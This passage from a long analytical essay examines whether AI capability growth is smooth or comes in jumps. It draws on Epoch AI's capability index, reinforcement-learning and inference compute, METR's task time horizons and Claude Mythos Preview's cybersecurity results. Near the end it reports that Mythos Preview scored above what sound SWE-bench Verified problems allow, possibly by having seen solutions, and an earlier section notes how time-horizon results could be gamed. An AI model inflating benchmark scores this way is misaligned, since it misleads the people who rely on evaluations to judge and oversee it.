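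The gains from o1 were uneven. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for top American high school mathematics students, while o1 solved 74%. The score on MMLU, the broad exam, rose only from 88% to 91%. Human judges strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

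Zhang and colleagues see the same pattern in open models. Base models already score close to the best that post-trained models achieve with the same pretraining compute on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but far below it on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. A new post-training method can therefore cause a large jump on one test and hardly any change on another.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

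Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a wider change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Three were made of straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five sped up gradually, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date.

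The researchers tested each curve on later data so that it would not score well merely for fitting the past. They fitted each curve to models released up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

The pair of lines predicted best across the first three measures. Reasoning models started above the earlier trend and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

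The evidence that progress got faster is stronger than the evidence for a sudden jump. For any one measure, several gradually accelerating curves also predicted well.

According to ECI figures that Epoch AI updated in September 2026, the best non-reasoning models had improved by about 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14. When o1-preview and o1-mini came out, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference is the estimated jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate. The estimate is rough because individual models often score several points above or below their line.

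The steeper slope soon mattered more than the jump. Extending the old line to September 2025 puts reasoning models about 12.5 points above it, or almost two years ahead.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers have targeted both subjects, and both suit reinforcement learning because computers can easily check the answers. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check, so someone who mainly wants help with a speech or a difficult negotiation may have noticed a much smaller change.

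### Whether the speed-up began before o1

An earlier Epoch AI analysis of the ECI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. The 90% interval for that date ended in August, also before their release. If this estimate is right, something other than reasoning models started the acceleration.

But that analysis required the two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump. Lines with slopes of about 6.4 and 14.2 points a year that are 4.7 points apart in September 2024 would have crossed

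4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in February. A real jump in September could therefore look like a bend in the trend several months before.

Non-reasoning models' scores are better evidence of an early start. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Over the next nine and a half months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 8.8 points, a rate of about 11 a year. The single slope of 6 points a year does not show this change. The original GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the earlier rate could have been higher, but non-reasoning models were clearly improving fast by late 2024.

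One reason may be that the two groups were never fully separate. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and written reasoning within the same few months. A model without a long chain of thought could still benefit from more post-training. Later breaks, such as Anthropic's in 2026, need other explanations, because reasoning models were already standard by then.

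### The compute used in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models added little to their training compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates the increase at only about 1%. For R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining.

The benefit of reasoning training far exceeded its cost. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that on three tests of science and mathematics, the early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. At the usual pace, pretraining compute takes 17 months to grow tenfold.

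A newer model can outperform an older one despite using less total training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher on the ECI.

Developers had used so little compute for reinforcement learning that they could increase it very quickly. This compute grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. In Ord's illustration, reinforcement learning rises tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, but total training compute rises by only about 9%. The first premise of the argument from steady inputs can thus be true of total training compute while the part that drives progress grows far faster.

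This can't continue for long. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 2 units to 11, or 5.5-fold, which is about a year's normal growth. Ord predicted in November 2025 that there might be another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that after that, reinforcement learning could no longer be scaled up without a large increase in total compute.

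The ECI did not show a slowdown in the following months. Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, scored 162.5, close to the 14-point line. That doesn't prove Ord wrong about reinforcement learning, since pretraining also improved in 2026, at least at OpenAI.

### S-shaped returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues ran the most systematic public study of what additional reinforcement learning brings, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. With the starting model and the problems held fixed, the success rate R followed an S-curve:

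R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, for example, the returns are:

| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
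|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

Two of these tenfold increases each produce about 41% of the gain, while the ones before and after each produce about 8%. The curve has no break, but a developer who raises compute tenfold in four months could climb half its height between two releases.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-chip-hour run that trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the curve closely predicted the second half. They left the earliest part of training out of their fits because it was less regular. Like the Apple formula for test scores, the method works best once improvement is under way.

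Changes to the method are harder to foresee. When the researchers used more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A fix like this improves results with almost no extra compute. In addition, some methods that lead at low compute fall behind at high compute. As with pretraining loss, a company's progress can therefore be uneven even if each method's returns to compute are smooth.

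### The compute spent on each answer

Much of the improvement in reasoning models depends on extra compute used to generate answers, which isn't counted in training compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed to be its base. He estimated how much better the reasoning model would do with answers of the same length, and how much more it gained by writing longer ones.

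| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens and so cost about 30 times as much. Epoch AI had earlier attributed only about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. But Ord points out that even with its reasoning mode turned off, the model gave answers about twice as long as the base model's.

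Reinforcement learning mattered despite this split, because without it the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. The training took little compute and happened once, but it let the model use large amounts of compute to produce better answers.

That makes the jump smaller for most users than it was on tests. If every answer had suddenly required 30 times as much computing power, serving the same number of customers would have used up almost two and a half years of growth in OpenAI's computing power at the 2025 pace. Long reasoning was therefore worth using first on difficult, valuable questions.

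Costs then fell quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold extra cost disappears in about one and a half to two years. Buyers therefore gain only gradually from a sudden improvement, as with AI Impacts' imaginary gun.

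Developers can substitute compute used per answer for compute used in reinforcement learning, and vice versa. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimates that 100 times more compute per answer typically raises a score from 20% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to do the same. Epoch AI considers the data too thin for a firm conclusion and notes that Khatri and colleagues' method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in compute. The ratio affects costs, but on either account the score rises gradually with compute.

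### Getting more out of a finished model

OpenAI's tests of o1 on the AIME show how much elicitation can add. The model solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, 83% when the testers took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts.

Percentages make these gains hard to compare, because scores flatten out near 100%. Under the S-curve that Ho and colleagues use for the ECI, capability differences on a single test are proportional to differences in the log-odds of the score s:

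ln(s / (1 − s))

On this scale, going from GPT-4o's 12% to o1's 74% is a gain of 3.0. Taking the most common of 64 answers adds about 0.5, and choosing from 1,000 adds about 1.5. So the best elicitation method added about half as much as the improvement from GPT-4o to o1, at least on this one exam. It required about a thousand times as much compute per problem.

A better prompt improved GPT-3 without any further training. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt containing good examples. The log-odds of preferring InstructGPT fell from 1.7 to 0.9, so the better prompt closed about half the gap between the two models.

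The effect can be larger still when answers are easy to check. OpenAI gave a version of o1 the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Submissions chosen at random from the model's programs would have earned an average of 156 points, and a better selection method earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Very few jobs have a free and reliable way to check 10,000 attempts.

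A gain from elicitation can come whenever someone finds a better way to use the model. A safety test with a simple prompt and one attempt may therefore badly underestimate what determined users will get the model to do a month later. The gains also run out, because repeated attempts help only if some of them are right.

### Large increases without large jumps

If reinforcement learning is so effective, increasing it by factors of ten might produce a series of jumps. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had considered that plausible for 2025. But his *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, reports that progress "didn't involve any very large jumps", even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

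Greenblatt's main measure was METR's time horizon. He thought it might have reached eight hours by August in a very fast year, but it fell well short. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term, so progress was roughly 50% faster than the historical average. He said the data were also consistent with a single bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to nearly the old pace. In a later Redwood Research essay, *Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, he counts perhaps two massive trend breaks in AI in about 20 years (large-scale deep learning and possibly generative pretraining) and does not count reasoning models as a third.

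The ECI supports him on the size of the steps. From o1's full release in December 2024 to June 2026, no model raised the record by more than 3.2 points, less than three months of progress at the new rate. o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 but scored only 4.4 points higher four months later, about what the 14-point line would give. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already made part of that gain two weeks before o3 came out.

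These small steps are compatible with Epoch AI's finding that progress became two to three times as fast. Scores rise with the logarithm of compute over much of the S-curve, so repeated tenfold increases in compute add similar amounts, and frequent releases divide the total gain into small steps. A single bump fits the ECI less well, because the steeper slope lasted at least until the middle of 2026.

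## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

Greenblatt judged progress in 2025 mainly by the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish. In the chain, the next step is from test scores to this measure. METR introduced it in 2025, and METR's chart became one of the best-known pieces of evidence that AI is improving exponentially.

### How METR builds the time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and that a program can score each result. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is their average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

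An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a − b·log₂ t

Here s is the chance of success and t is the task length. The number a is higher for more capable models, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

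*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) records METR's first estimates of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply that b is about 0.57, so GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time on a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The two hours are also for someone new to the project, since METR compares its contractors to a new hire or a freelancer, who would take longer than someone who already knew it.

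### The record since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Epoch AI links this speed-up to reasoning models.

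| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

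The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's estimates using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

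A doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, had already found this pace, and put the pace before 2024 at about threefold a year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute, but there was no sign of one by November.

The trend has been a fair guide to later horizons, though its estimates were too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated in January 2026 that the seven-month doubling would bring the horizon to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. In March, after Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, which is between her two guesses.

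Opus 4.6 looked like a jump when it came out, but METR's data can't show whether one occurred. Its horizon was 2.25 times that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months earlier. At one doubling every 89 days, that gain would take about three and a half months, so Opus 4.6 was about one month ahead of the trend. But the interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and growing from the low end to the high end at the same pace would take nearly eleven months. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* point out that the model's 80% horizon was close to the existing trend, which suggests some of the apparent jump was noise.

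### Why small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon so much

In its simplest form, a long task is a chain of steps in which any mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the q^r formula used earlier for arithmetic gives its chance of finishing a task of any length. Setting that chance to one half gives the 50% horizon in steps:

horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p

The horizon is about 69 steps when p = 0.99, 138 when p = 0.995 and 693 when p = 0.999. For small error rates, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon about ten times as long, just as the same increase in k multiplied the output of Fermi's pile by ten, because both results depend on the small gap that remains below 1.

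How the horizon changes over time then depends on how the error rate falls. Suppose two developers both start with an error rate of 5% per step. One cuts it by a percentage point every year, and the other halves it every year.

| Year | Error falling by a point a year | Horizon in steps | Error halving every year | Horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 | 5% | 14 |
| 1 | 4% | 17 | 2.5% | 27 |
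| 2 | 3% | 23 | 1.25% | 55 |
| 3 | 2% | 34 | 0.63% | 111 |
| 4 | 1% | 69 | 0.31% | 221 |
| 5 | 0% | unlimited | 0.16% | 443 |

The second developer's horizon doubles every year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The first developer's horizon is shorter for four years but becomes infinite in the fifth, because its error rate falls in a straight line to zero. A third possibility is that some errors never go away. If 0.5% of steps always fail, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, the horizon levels off at about 138 steps.

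METR's 2025 paper found that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. It also found no sign of levelling off. But several accelerating curves predicted well when Epoch AI tested them on data up to early 2026, so the data do not rule out a slow upward bend.

Cotra describes another way to get runaway growth, even if the error rate never reaches zero. One person has to debug a failing test alone because each action depends on the last, but a team can split up a month-long project. If every very long project is a bundle of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.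 But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and that it's unclear how far the approach will go.

If she is right, the horizon would have a threshold at around a few weeks of work. METR's definition partly avoids the problem because it does not count a bundle of separate jobs, such as a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, as one long task.

### Whether each step is equally likely to fail

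METR's data do not fit a constant failure rate very well. If the rate were constant, every model's 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). For GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5, so its success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate implies. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed 36% of the time according to METR's curve, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate.

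One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If failures came only from chance errors at some step, six attempts at a task near the 50% horizon would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. So whether GPT-5 finishes a task depends largely on what the task requires.

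Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty, but they let difficulty follow a flexible curve. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

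METR estimated GPT-4o's time horizon at about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at about an hour, so much of the gain between them came in the range where extra length added little difficulty. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore reflect METR's choice of tasks. That choice is unlikely to explain all of the speed-up, because progress on the ECI and the mathematics tests also accelerated, and the horizon kept growing quickly after it passed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

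Small gains are magnified in the horizon even without a constant failure rate. On METR's curve, any fixed increase in a multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. With GPT-5's value of b, a model doubles its horizon if its success rate on tasks as long as its old horizon rises from 50% to 64%. The formula Ho and colleagues found to relate their capability score to the horizon has the same property. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, as they estimated, the horizon doubles about every four months under their formula.

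### How far to trust the hours

The same magnification applies to measurement errors. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths it examines, so solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. A developer could do that by training on similar problems, which developers have commercial reasons to do anyway.

The enlarged set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut one GPT-4 model's by 57%. Cotra says that Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which leaves few tasks on which a stronger model could do clearly better.

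METR staff warn against taking single figures literally. When the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, Thomas Kwa wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The statistical method also matters more when models solve nearly every task. Alexander Barry explains in another note for METR (2026) that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

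The doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

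An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the longest tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures indicate, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

### Horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with complete instructions and an automatic score, while an employee may have to find out what a colleague wants and decide whether the result is good enough. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed the automatic tests in a common benchmark.

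The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

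Two days before the update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for how well agents do work assigned by the company's researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

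In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) used these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He compared horizons at 80% success. His ratios imply that the horizon on internal work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google (Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI). He also estimated benchmark horizons for the same companies' models from their ECI scores, which were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A similar estimate for the best models on 1 September came to 26.7 hours, or 133 times the 12-minute figure for OpenAI.

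The ratio of 133 is the weakest of these. METR's own estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. If that is its 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon is shorter by the same ratio as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon is about 7 hours. That is 36 times the 12 minutes at OpenAI, close to Naam's figure of 33, so his smaller ratios hold up reasonably well.

The choice of an 80% threshold also widens the gap. If OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on internal work is probably around two hours or a little more, which is ten to twenty times shorter than METR's figure of a working week. The gap may narrow further if OpenAI's task lengths are based on its own researchers' times, because METR's contractors would take longer on the same tasks.

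A good explanation for the very short horizon at 80% is that some real tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. Suppose GPT-5's curve holds for possible tasks, but 15% of the tasks people assign can't be done, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon drops from 25 minutes to under 5, although the model is no less capable. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed at only 80%. METR's tasks rarely have this problem, because people completed most of them.

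How much of the gap this explains depends on how many hopeless tasks researchers assign. In any case, it would be wrong to take METR's hours as a description of office work, as both Naam and METR say. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Naam's other claim, which matters more for smoothness, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, the smooth trend on benchmarks would not carry over to usefulness. But four months is a short record, and success rates on real work can stay flat while models improve, because people give better agents harder tasks. METR found similar exponential trends at different levels in several other fields, also using benchmarks.

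The time horizon thus rises smoothly on a logarithmic scale, but it measures only the length of well-specified, checkable software tasks that models can do about half the time. The success rate on tasks of a particular length also changes gradually. With GPT-5's value of b, the success rate on four-hour tasks takes almost five doublings of the horizon to climb from 20% to 80%, or about a year and a half at the current pace. But that rate is an average over many different four-hour tasks, and someone who needs only one of them may find that every model fails at it until one model succeeds almost every time.

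## Claude Mythos Preview and software exploits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model had made a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source projects, so that they could repair their code first. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers a way into essentially all the software on Earth. People cite this model as a jump more often than any other. METR could establish only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, so the evidence for a jump comes from other measures.

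### Five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic drew a straight line through the AECI scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at that rate.

The score is uncertain. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for the new model, which leaves few tests that can measure its level precisely. In a later fit, the 95% interval for the best version of Mythos Preview ran from 156.2 to 162.8, wider than the 5.8-point lead.

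Anthropic also measured whether its trend had become steeper. With Opus 4.5 as the turning point, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times. With Opus 4.6 as the turning point, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The reason for the wide range is easiest to see if the model at the turning point lies exactly on the old line. Then

slope ratio = 1 + lead / gap

where the lead is how many months the new model is ahead of the old line, and the gap is the number of months between the turning point and the new model.

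| Turning point | Gap | Lead | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 5.1 months | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.5 months | 5.1 months | 2.1 |
| A model from a year earlier | 12 months | 5.1 months | 1.4 |

These ratios differ somewhat from Anthropic's because real models don't fall exactly on the line. But the same lead gives a ratio of 1.4 or 3.6 depending only on where the analyst puts the turning point.

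A short gap also magnifies the effect of any error in the new score. With Opus 4.6 as the turning point, moving Mythos Preview's score from the bottom of its interval to the top raises the ratio from about 2.4 to 5.3. The ratio also depends on the announcement date, and would have been 1.8 if Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later.

Only later models could show whether this was a jump or a trend break. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. This is only weak evidence against a trend break, because Anthropic had probably done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before anyone there could benefit from Mythos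 Preview.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is a better test. Anthropic scored it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. The gain of 2.4 points in two months is almost exactly what the old slope of 13.6 points a year would give. A slope of 28.8 points a year would have given about 5 points, and a slope of 67.4 nearly 12.

Mythos 5.1 followed in September and scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, compared with the roughly 3 points expected from the old slope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model concludes that Mythos Preview was a one-time event that raised the trend line without making it steeper. The scores fit that conclusion well, but each has a margin of error of several points, so five months of data can't rule out a moderately steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026) also notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR has since estimated that AI research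 at Anthropic is running about 1.9 times as fast.

### A smaller lead over other developers

Anthropic's line includes only its own models, and by early 2026 OpenAI was ahead. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists scores from the public version of the index: 160 for an OpenAI model from March, 156 for Anthropic's February model, and 157 for Opus 4.7.

Epoch AI could not score Mythos Preview in the usual way, but *How good is Mythos?* estimates its public score at 160.4, using results Anthropic published. That is about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to almost four months ahead. A different choice of benchmarks gives 161.5, or two months ahead. Much of the five-month jump therefore came from Anthropic catching up with a rival.

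Even the one or two months may be an overestimate, because the comparison dates other models from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement. The public first got a model of this class in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

How far Mythos Preview was ahead of trend varies widely by benchmark. It was on trend in a test of computer use and about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems. On an older set, SWE-bench Verified, it was ten months ahead, but that figure is hard to believe. OpenAI had audited part of the set and found faults in 82 of its 500 problems, many of which reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 94%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, perhaps because it had seen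 the solutions in training. Anthropic says memorisation was not a primary explanation for the model's gains.

The lead on SWE-bench Verified also looks large because scores had barely risen in the year before, as with OpenAI's pretraining loss.

### Whether the inputs jumped too

Anthropic has not published Mythos Preview's training compute. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz attributes the model's lead over the Opus line to its larger size. Mythos Preview was expensive to run, costing four to five times as much per token as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards.

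By Ho and colleagues' averages, five months of progress is about 0.23 units of capability, and a tenfold increase in training compute adds 0.39. A run with about four times the usual compute would therefore be enough to explain the lead. A developer could do that by moving existing machines to a single training run, without new chips or ideas.

Outside observers have guessed that training Claude Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations. That would not be unusual for the industry. The largest known training run of mid-2025, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, and fivefold annual growth from there gives about 1.7 × 10^27 by April 2026. It could still have been a large step for Anthropic, whose earlier runs may have been much smaller than the industry's largest.

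Anthropic instead attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its human researchers, and says it interviewed them to confirm that AI had given little help. It has kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check how much those advances contributed or whether they made a larger model possible.

Two later models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, stayed on the old line, as one would expect if the jump came from size. But by September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 160.7, slightly above the 159.5 that Mythos 5 scored in the same fit. If Opus 5 is smaller than Mythos 5, something other than size must have raised its score. Anthropic may have applied the same research advances to it, or trained it on the larger model's answers.

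If Anthropic simply used four times the usual compute, then the input jumped, and capability may still have risen quite smoothly with compute. A research advance would instead be one of the rare big ideas that the argument from steady inputs leaves out.

### Exploits and the cybersecurity index

An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. Finding a flaw means noticing a mistake in the code, such as a missing check on an input's length. Exploiting it means working out how to use the mistake to do something the owner does not allow, such as running the attacker's own program, though many flaws only ever cause a crash.

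Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index using the same method as the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

*How good is Mythos?*, written a month earlier, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It pooled the results then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than one month ahead of trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Its best evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in which the model gets a description of each flaw and must trigger it. Mythos Preview scored 83%, almost exactly on trend, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 and 82% for GPT-5.5.

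Part of the disagreement arises because there are two versions of the model. Some testers had an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. *How good is Mythos?*, which seems to rely on the UK government's AI Security Institute's tests of the early version, reports that no model had completed the institute's harder simulated network. The April version later did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

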